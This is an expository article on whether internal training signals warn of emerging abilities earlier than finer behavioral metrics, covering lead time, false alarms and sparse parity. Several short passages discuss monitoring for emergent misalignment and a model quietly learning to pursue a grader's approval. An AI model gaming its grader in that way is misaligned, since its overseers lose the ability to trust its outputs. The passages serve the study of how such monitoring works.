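# Do internal early warnings beat finer-grained behavioral metrics of the same change?

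## What counts as an early warning, and how lead time is measured

A neural network learns through thousands or millions of small adjustments to its numerical parameters, and researchers usually track its progress by testing it at intervals. For some abilities, the test score stays near zero for most of training and then climbs steeply. Measurements taken inside the network sometimes change well before the climb, and researchers have proposed them as early warnings that a network is about to gain an ability or a fault that its answers do not yet show. Whether they count as early warnings depends on what else an observer could have measured at the same time.

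The lead time of an internal warning depends on which behavioral metric it is compared with. Suppose a quantity inside a network begins to change at step 2,000 of training, and the network's test accuracy rises 8,000 steps later, at step 10,000. Accuracy records only whether each answer is right, so it can miss earlier changes in the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If that probability began climbing at step 3,000 but stayed too low to change any answers until step 10,000, the internal quantity led the network's behavior by only 1,000 steps, and the other 7,000 came from scoring answers only as right or wrong. If the probability instead stayed flat until step 9,500, the accuracy curve would look the same, but the internal quantity would have led behavior by 7,500 steps.

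### Internal measures and behavioral metrics

At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter, or weight, would affect the error. These rates of change are called gradients. The algorithm then uses them to adjust the weights slightly to lower the error. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and much of the evidence on early warning comes from researchers who analyzed checkpoints after training ended.

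A network produces an answer through a forward pass, in which the input goes through successive layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations, and the final results are the logits, one raw score for each possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the possible next tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The correct-answer log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. It is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer, about −0.7 at a probability of one half and about −4.6 at one in a hundred. The cross-entropy loss, which language models are usually trained to reduce, is the average of this log-probability over a test, with the sign reversed.

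An internal measure is a number computed from a network's weights, gradients or activations. A behavioral metric uses only the network's outputs, including the probabilities it assigns to them. Loss is therefore behavioral, even though measuring it takes more access than reading the text of an answer. Accuracy and exact match are thresholded metrics because they count each answer as right or wrong. Loss and log-probability are continuous metrics, which change with even small shifts in the output probabilities.

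Loss can improve substantially while accuracy doesn't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every item of a test. Accuracy can stay at zero throughout if one wrong answer remains slightly more probable on each item. Meanwhile, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8. The argument that some apparently sudden abilities are artifacts of the metric starts from this gap.

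### Onset, lead time and detection

The onset of a change is the training step at which a chosen metric first crosses a chosen threshold. Lead time is the onset of the behavioral change minus the step at which the warning fired, so a positive lead time means the warning came first. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs or checkpoints without the change that trigger the warning.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures lead time from the alarm, when the predicted rate of misaligned answers rises above 6%, to the start of the danger, when the observed rate crosses the same threshold. In the 24 cases where both rates crossed it, the alarm came before the observed crossing in 4, at the same time in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero, so a monitor like this can track a change closely without giving advance warning of it.

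Common statistics can hide the difference between detecting a failure and warning of it early. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied this difference over a shorter timescale, the tokens of a single response. They used a simple failure in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it hits the length limit. Monitors for such failures are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. A rule that checked only whether the response had reached the limit scored almost perfectly, but it gave no early warning because it fires on the last token. AUROC also hid differences between probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. In one model, AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read. But the probe flagged some of the 256 tokens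 before the repetition began, and the share it flagged varied sevenfold across layers.

### Lead time made by thresholds

Lead time depends on the thresholds chosen for the warning and the event, and that choice alone can produce a lead. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10,000)/500)), where *t* is the training step. Accuracy passes 10% at 10,000 − 500 ln 9, near step 8,900, and 99% at 10,000 + 500 ln 99, near step 12,300. Calling the first crossing the warning and the second the event gives a lead of about 3,400 steps from a single metric, without any internal measurement. Moving the event threshold from 95% to 99% adds about 800 steps to the lead. Zhao makes the same point about grokking, in which generalization arrives long after the network has fitted its training data perfectly. The reported delay depends on the accuracy chosen to mark its end.

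The comparison is lopsided if a researcher times the internal measure at its first visible change but accuracy near the end of its rise. To guard against this, the researcher can time both curves at the same fraction of their total rise, such as half, and report how the lead time changes with the thresholds chosen.

The same curve can also represent the probability of the right answer on a single question. Far below the midpoint, the logarithm of that probability is very nearly (t − 10,000)/500, so it rises at an almost constant rate, from −16 at step 2,000 to −10 at step 5,000 and −4 at step 8,000. At step 5,000 the probability is still below one in 20,000, too low for any accuracy test to register, even though its logarithm has been rising steadily. Real networks need not follow such a curve. If the probability of the right answer stays constant, so does its logarithm, and an internal measure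 that changes during that time provides information that the outputs do not contain.

The choice of starting point can distort lead time as much as the choice of threshold. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) gives an example from machine maintenance, where engineers ran bearings until they failed and looked for the first sign of wear. An earlier analysis used the first 20% of each bearing's known lifetime as the healthy reference period. Its median warning came at 20.13% of a bearing's life, almost as soon as that period ended, so the apparent lead of four fifths of the bearing's life mostly reflected how long the bearing went on to last. With a reference period fixed in time, a score from a neural network's embeddings gave usable warning on six of nine bearings, with a median lead of 1.5 minutes. A conventional measure did so on all nine, with a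 median lead of 74 minutes.

### What a rate of zero leaves open

Many behaviors that worry developers have no single right answer to track, so an evaluator samples responses and measures the rate at which the behavior appears. Suppose none of 64 responses shows it. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^64, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.6%. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, approximates the upper limit as 3/*n* when none of *n* patients has the event, and warns against reading a count of zero as proof that a treatment does no harm.

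A behavior could grow a hundredfold, from 0.01% of responses to 1%, and a test of 64 samples would still miss it more often than not. An internal measure that moved during that growth would appear to change before the behavior did, when it had only changed before the small test detected the behavior.

Log-probabilities can measure responses that are too rare to show up in a practical number of samples. The evaluator attaches a chosen response to the prompt, runs one forward pass, and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. A response with a probability of one in 100,000 has a log-probability of about −11.5, but it would take about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. However, each log-probability applies only to one exact wording, and cheating or deceit can be worded in countless ways, so the evaluator has to choose examples to represent the whole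 class. A change in the model's style could change the log-probabilities of those examples even if the behavior stays the same.

### The terms of a fair comparison

An internal measure and a behavioral metric have to be compared on the same runs and the same checkpoints, because runs that differ only in their random starting point reach an ability at different times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) under identical settings, and the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying it appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The internal measure was how strongly an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, looked back to the previous token. The order in which the runs crossed a threshold on this measure nearly matched the order in which the ability emerged,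 with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to favor the loss, ordered the runs equally well. But the internal measure crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability emerged, compared with 50 for the loss, a difference that rank correlation doesn't capture.

The behavioral metric should also be the best one available, and a continuous metric isn't always the best. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that loss averaged over all text can fall smoothly while individual abilities jump. It describes a more specific metric for the use of context, the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, which isolates what the model gains from having more to read. That score changes abruptly in a stretch of training where the overall loss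 shows only a small bump. One could object that Howe's loss threshold averages over too much, but a graded score for copying itself did no better, since its early rise did not help predict when the ability would arrive. It is less clear that De Negri and colleagues compared their probes with the best behavioral metrics. On two of three models, their probes typically fired 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, while none of six rules based on the text or on the model's confidence warned much more often than random alarms. But the probes were trained, while the rules were fixed formulas with a few tuned settings, so a classifier trained on the output probabilities might have closed some of the gap.

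The lead times of two alarms are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, since an alarm that fires at the first step of every run would have the longest lead. Estimating that rate requires runs in which the change never happens. Howe created such runs, for instance by removing from the training data the repetition that makes copying worth learning, and the internal alarm fired in none of the ten. Howe then built an artificial language in which looking back one token helps for a different reason and blocked copying again. This time the same alarm fired in all ten runs. A revised rule that also required a behavioral signal gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. The small number of runs limits these estimates too. Zero false alarms in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate of 26%, and zero in 33 with a rate of nearly 9%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a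 false alarm.

Finally, the thresholds should be fixed before anyone sees the runs that will test them. In much of the literature, researchers instead take apart a finished network, derive a progress measure from its mechanism, and compute it retroactively on saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations of internal change preceding behavioral change are retrospective in this way. Such a study can show that a precursor existed, but someone watching the run live would not have known which of the many internal quantities to watch. Howe fixed the alarm and its forecast interval before training models on two new configurations. The ability then appeared within the interval in 10 of 10 runs for one configuration and 9 of 10 for the other.

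### Incremental validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they sold new tests to employers and clinics that already had interviews and records. In *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, Hunsley and Meyer (2003) trace the answer to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a new test must predict better than the existing data alone. He named this requirement incremental validity, and he also wanted a new test to beat simpler and cheaper tests. Applied to early warnings, this means predicting the change from the behavioral metrics alone, then again with the internal measure added. The internal measure is credited only with the improvement between the two predictions.

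That difference depends heavily on what the first prediction includes. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model that reads the full record of an AI agent's work can improve on predictions of the result's quality based on the visible outcome and cost. Over 1,255 records, the largest judge model raised AUROC by 0.050. When the baseline also included eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test, the gain shrank to 0.020, and the stricter interval for it included zero. The judge's score is not an internal measure, but the gain from adding an internal measure is calculated the same way.

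A poor baseline can even make a worthless measure look useful. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which hot weather drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples made this error more likely because they made the leftover association easier to detect. Accuracy is a similarly rough measure, so if an internal measure adds predictive information beyond accuracy, it may add only what a log-probability would have supplied.

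The difficulty of getting the extra information matters most when the question is what a system has learned to pursue. A model in training might come to aim at a grader's approval instead of at the task, while its ordinary answers look the same for a long time. An internal sign of that shift would be valuable, but finding it requires access to weights or activations, which outside evaluators often lack, and knowledge of which internal quantity corresponds to the aim. Howe concedes that for most capabilities of concern, nobody knows the precursor. False alarms are also a problem when the fault is rare. If one run in a hundred develops it, an alarm that catches every case at a 5% false-alarm rate will be wrong about five out of every six times it goes off, and each false alarm may stop an expensive run. Scoring a few dozen telltale responses takes a few dozen forward passes and requires no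 theory of how the network works inside. To justify the extra work, an internal warning has to arrive earlier than that behavioral score or make fewer mistakes.

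## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale

The dispute over thresholded metrics began with comparisons between finished models of different sizes. Developers had found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as they add parameters, data and computation. Scores on individual tasks did not always improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than random guessing and a larger one did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the small models.

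Arithmetic was the best-known case. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations in training, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model was still at chance, and Google's PaLM rose above it only at 540 billion parameters. If useful abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones might too, so a sign that changes before the score does would be useful.

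### How exact match turns a steady gain into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's choice of metric produces many of these jumps. Suppose the right answer to a question is *L* tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability *p* when all the earlier ones are right. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect answer, so the average score over many questions is about p^L. This is approximate because it assumes *p* is the same for every token and every question, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false for real models.

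For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Probability per token | Log-probability per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The log-probability improves mostly between the first two rows, while exact match is still low, and exact match improves mostly after that. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when *p* is 0.5 and more than 6 points when *p* is 0.95.

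A scaling law makes the jump look even sharper, because researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis. Suppose the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Since *p* is e raised to the power of minus the loss, exact match on ten tokens goes from about one in ten million to 0.0003, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.37. The first three models look incapable and the last two seem to have acquired a skill, although the loss fell by the same factor each time. The logarithm of p^L is *L* times the logarithm of *p*, so a plot of the logarithm of the exact-match score would show no jump.

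Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the flat stretch at the start of the curve both to the metric and to having too few test questions, since a model with a true score of 0.001 will usually get zero on a test of 100 questions.

In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 acquired three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits. This pattern fits the formula p^L, which predicts that longer answers should arrive later. But longer sums may also be harder per digit, which the formula doesn't account for.

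Sudden gains on multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, since the answer can be a single letter. Accuracy on these tests rises abruptly if the right option becomes more probable than the wrong ones on many questions at similar model sizes.

### Rescoring the same answers

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered at the time, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when the correct answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the model's answer, performance improved steadily with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match,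 and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Four model sizes give little basis for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially with a 26-fold gap between the largest two. Token edit distance is also not strictly continuous, because it counts each token as right or wrong. It changes earlier than exact match because it gives credit for partly correct answers. A log-probability would also register changes in tokens the model still gets wrong.

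Their second test covered BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. In a hand-labeled list of emergent abilities on those tasks, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those metrics. For a more direct comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model assigns to each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

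Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained image-compressing networks of increasing size, whose average reconstruction error fell smoothly. When they scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly for some cutoffs. Networks that classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy showed a similar jump when they had to get several characters right in a row to earn any credit. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not that it did so in every reported case. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

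Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved across model sizes at which the usual scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this settled the matter, partly because the jump remained on three tasks that require written answers, even under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues later weakened that objection by showing in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also respond sharply to small changes in the error rate per token.

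The other reason, which has held up better, is that Wei and colleagues could not tell from the early improvement in loss at what model size the jump would come. When a metric improves steadily from the smallest model onward, there is no obvious point at which to raise an alarm. On the tasks with written answers, the most distinctive change in the continuous metric was a bend in the loss curve, and it came at about the size where the thresholded metric, error rate, began to fall.

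### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss (their average loss on the general text they learn from) instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of math word problems in each language. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

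Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both had a tipping point at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but this need not be the hidden early progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because a model can lower its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 0.25. Before the tipping point, the models in this study never scored below 0.75.

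Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as the published values suggest, then only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks they plotted. If so, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability appears only in the largest model. This rebuttal depends on an inference about how the scores were calculated, but the guessing baseline matters whenever the Brier score is used as an early warning.

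For MMLU and C-Eval, then, switching to the probability of the correct choice would not have given an earlier warning. The pretraining loss, which is also a behavioral metric, might have given one because it fell steadily toward 2.2, but only if an observer already knew that 2.2 was the threshold. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four difficult datasets, so those runs could not have revealed the threshold. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to models that differ in either.

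Chance can also affect whether a model of a given size shows an ability, but most scaling studies train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

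A researcher who trains one network per size can mistake a change in the share of runs that succeed for a threshold in size. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. With a single run at each size, the researcher will see failure followed by success 42% of the time, and the reverse 12% of the time. The first result looks like an ability that emerges with scale and the second like one that scale destroys, but both come from the same rise in the success rate.

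To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error score, the highest loss on any token of the right answer, averaged over the test. The two groups remained. They found the same pattern in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training it further from 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some runs scored near zero because they failed to give a valid option, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on MMLU answers also fell into separate groups, and in some settings these groups were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The loss on the training data did not split into groups.

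So the differences between successful and failed runs are real, and they remain when performance is measured with a continuous metric. But comparing finished runs doesn't show whether the task loss in the successful ones started to fall well before exact match rose, which determines the lead time. The differences also show why a forecast from model size alone can fail. At some sizes, the same recipe produces both outcomes, and only a measurement on the particular run could tell them apart.

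### Why the correct answer's log-probability can mislead

The log-probability of the correct answer is the natural replacement for accuracy, and it tracks scale closely. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed it through each step of the calculation that ends in multiple-choice accuracy, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training computation across the models in a family.

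The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability doesn't change the ranking of the models. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, after which only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

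The rescaling causes the problem because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer on one question and have no effect on the next.

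The log-probability of the correct answer can rise without the tested ability improving. Early in training, a language model puts most of its probability on text that isn't one of the options. Suppose it gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.001, then learns from the test's format to give each one 0.24. The log-probability of the right letter rises from −6.9 to −1.4 on every question, but the model is no better at picking the right answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) reports the general finding.

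Rescaling over the options removes this effect but not the effect of confidence. A model that puts 0.97 on a randomly chosen option and 0.01 on each of the other three has an average correct-answer log-probability of −3.46. If it instead puts 0.25 on every option, the average rises to −1.39, again with no new knowledge. Wei and colleagues saw something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together, and they separated only at about the size where accuracy improved substantially.

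Given these cases, a better behavioral baseline for multiple-choice tests may be the log-probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong option. The model answers correctly when this margin is above zero. Learning the format raises both terms equally and doesn't change the margin, while real progress on a question can raise the margin long before it reaches zero. A loss of confidence can also change the margin. The model that puts 0.97 on a random option has a margin of about +4.6 on the quarter of questions it guesses correctly and −4.6 on the rest, an average of −2.3. If it switches to 0.25 on every option, the average rises to zero without any new knowledge. Guessing alone can't lift the average above zero on a test where each option is equally often right, so only an average above zero is clear evidence of knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the probability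 of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

Averaging can hide progress even with a well-chosen metric. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. The two trends initially offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began its final rise. Separate curves for easy and hard questions would have shown these changes while the overall score was flat, without looking inside the model.

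### Forecasting a jump from outputs

When a task has many acceptable answers, as in programming, the log-probability of one reference answer can miss most of the model's ability. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead estimated very small success rates by sampling. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until one passes an automatic check. If the success rate is *p*, this takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the number of attempts gives an estimate of *p* even when the model would score zero on an ordinary test.

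This method can take a lot of computation. Collecting ten successes gives a typical relative error of about one third, which requires about 10,000 attempts at a success rate of one in 1,000 and about a million at one in 100,000. The method also needs a quick, reliable check, such as running a program against tests. Where such a check exists, the comparison should include this estimate whenever someone proposes an internal measure as the earlier signal.

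In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of a task, moves the jump in performance to less capable models. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to how the jump moved, and used it to predict when models would perform the task without fine-tuning. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Zhao and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that smaller models may have enough capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in ordinary training. This method uses only outputs, but it requires permission to train the model and examples of the ability.

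All of these studies compare behavioral metrics with one another. They raise the standard that an internal measure has to meet, but none of them tests whether one meets it. The experiments with many seeds would be a good setting for that test, since the same recipe produces both successes and failures, and the failures would provide a false-alarm rate. A researcher could save checkpoints from each run and test whether a number computed from the weights or activations identifies the future successes earlier than the task loss or answer margin measured on the same checkpoints. The comparison would then be within single training runs rather than across models of different sizes, so lead time would have its usual meaning.

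## Sparse parity: progress that the loss barely shows

In some training runs, the loss stays flat for as long as accuracy does, so tracking loss instead of accuracy reveals little. The standard example is sparse parity, a task that Barak, Edelman and colleagues used to study sudden learning in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Their networks' weights moved steadily toward a solution while loss and accuracy both stayed near the level of random guessing.

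### A task without partial credit

Each input is a list of *n* random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of *k* of them, and the network has to learn from labeled examples which *k* matter. Suppose *n* is 50 and the label is the product of the 4th, 17th and 30th signs. If these are +1, −1 and −1, the label is +1. Flipping any one of them flips the label, and the other 47 have no effect.

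Someone who has found coordinates 4 and 17 still can't beat chance, because coordinate 30 is an independent coin flip that decides whether the label matches their product or its opposite. Averaged over all inputs, the product of a guessed set of coordinates has zero correlation with the label unless the set is exactly right. So 19,599 of the 19,600 possible sets of three look equally bad.

Algebra can solve the problem quickly if the labels contain no errors. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works from noisy averages over examples, and methods limited to such averages can't do much better than trying every set.

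### How the gradient singles out the right coordinates

Barak and colleagues found that the first gradient already contains weak information about which coordinates are relevant. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. At the start of training, the gradient on its weight for coordinate *j* is proportional to the average product of three things: the label, coordinate *j*, and a 1 or 0 for whether the neuron is on. If *j* is one of the *k* relevant coordinates, it also appears in the label, and the two copies cancel because its square is 1, leaving *k* − 1 coordinates in the product. If *j* is irrelevant, the product contains *k* + 1 coordinates.

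The size of the gradient therefore depends on how strongly the neuron's on/off state correlates with products of *k* − 1 or *k* + 1 inputs. These correlations are called Fourier coefficients. When the starting weights are random signs, the neuron acts as a majority vote over its inputs, with some inputs reversed. For an even *k*, a majority vote correlates more strongly with products of *k* − 1 inputs than of *k* + 1, and the difference is the Fourier gap. With *n* = 51 and *k* = 4, the gradient is about 0.00115 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one.

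Both numbers are tiny compared with the variation between examples. The number of examples needed to tell them apart is on the order of one over the gap squared, roughly 900,000 here, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of *n*. As training continues, the random pushes mostly cancel and the relevant weights grow faster than the rest. In Barak and colleagues' weight plots, the loss falls visibly only after the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

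Their main theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss, which penalizes an answer until it is right by a set margin. The theorem assumes that *k* is even, *n* is at least on the order of k^4, the starting weights are random signs, and each batch is very large. Under these conditions, with suitable learning rates for each layer, training reaches any chosen low error with high probability. In the proof, one large step gives the relevant weights nearly equal values and leaves the others much smaller. The second layer then only has to learn how the label depends on the sum of the relevant coordinates. The required width depends on *k* but not on *n*.

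The theorem doesn't fully explain ordinary training, which uses small batches and moves the weights while the signal is still accumulating. It also relies on random signs for the starting weights. In small cases, Barak and colleagues calculated gaps of similar size for many networks with Gaussian or uniform starting weights. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that for a vote with unequal random weights, the Fourier coefficients are on average exponentially small in the number of coordinates. The gap can be larger if each neuron has fewer inputs. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that with *s* inputs per neuron, the signal scales as s^(−(k−1)/2), provided some neuron's inputs include the other relevant coordinates.

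### The progress measure and the experiments

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict the time left until the network solves the task. This definition is so loose that, for a program that tries every set in a fixed order, the step number alone qualifies. Later definitions differ on whether the measure must precede the change. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) derive their measures from a reverse-engineered circuit and require a measure to precede the change and be causally linked to it. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) require only that some rule applied to the measure indicate whether the change has occurred, which a measure with no lead time can satisfy.

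The most direct measure for parity is the size of the weights on the relevant coordinates, but computing it requires knowing which coordinates are relevant. Barak and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't require this, the largest distance any single weight has moved from its starting value. An irrelevant weight moves roughly like a random walk, so its distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A relevant weight also drifts steadily, and this drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it eventually dominates. The measure rose above what random walks would produce while the loss was still flat.

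The experiments covered a wide range of networks, including ReLU networks, single neurons, networks that multiply weighted sums, and transformers. The broad comparison used *n* from 10 to 30 and *k* from 2 to 4, with 25 trials per setting and a limit of 100,000 steps. More detailed runs on selected networks went up to *n* = 40 and *k* = 8. For small *n*, training time grew roughly as *n* raised to a small multiple of *k*. In most settings, the error plateaued and then dropped sharply, but wide networks with polynomial activations had no plateau.

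The researchers varied the network width from one neuron to three million, with 1,000 runs per setting, to check whether training was just a random search that got lucky. A random search should speed up in proportion to the number of neurons, but training did not. Extra width mainly made very slow runs less common.

These experiments support the claim that progress accumulates during the plateau. They are weaker evidence for an early warning, because Barak and colleagues set no alarm threshold, report no lead times, and compare the weight movement with theoretical random walks instead of with runs that never learn.

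### What a larger test would have shown

The log-probability doesn't help here because it is even less sensitive than accuracy to a slight advantage over guessing. If a network's answers have a correlation of *e* with the true label, its accuracy is *e*/2 above one half, but the lowest loss it can reach with those answers is only about *e*²/2 below the 0.693 of pure guessing. At *e* = 0.02, accuracy rises by one percentage point and the loss falls by 0.0002.

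A small correlation is still detectable with enough labeled examples. It can be estimated by multiplying each output by its label and averaging over *N* examples. If the outputs are scaled to have a variance of one, the standard error of that average is about 1/√N. A correlation of *e* therefore equals one standard error at 1/e² examples and three at 9/e². A test of 10,000 examples can reliably detect a correlation of 0.03 but not one of 0.003.

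One of the simplified networks that Barak and colleagues analyze divides the inputs into *k* equal blocks with one relevant coordinate in each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. During training, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, so growth is slow at first and speeds up as the weights increase. With three or more relevant coordinates, nearly all the training time passes before the error falls much below chance.

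Suppose four of 100 inputs are relevant, every weight starts at 1, and the gradients are exact. The irrelevant weights stay at 1, and each relevant weight *w* grows at rate w³. The correlation between the raw output and the label is (w²/(w² + 24))². The table gives time as a fraction of the time at which *w* would become infinite.

| Time elapsed | Relevant weight | Correlation with label | Accuracy | Examples for one standard error |
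|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.0016 | 50.03% | 390,000 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.020 | 50.5% | 2,400 |
| 89% | 3 | 0.074 | 52.2% | 180 |
| 96% | 5 | 0.26 | 61.5% | 15 |
| 98% | 7 | 0.45 | 75.9% | 5 |

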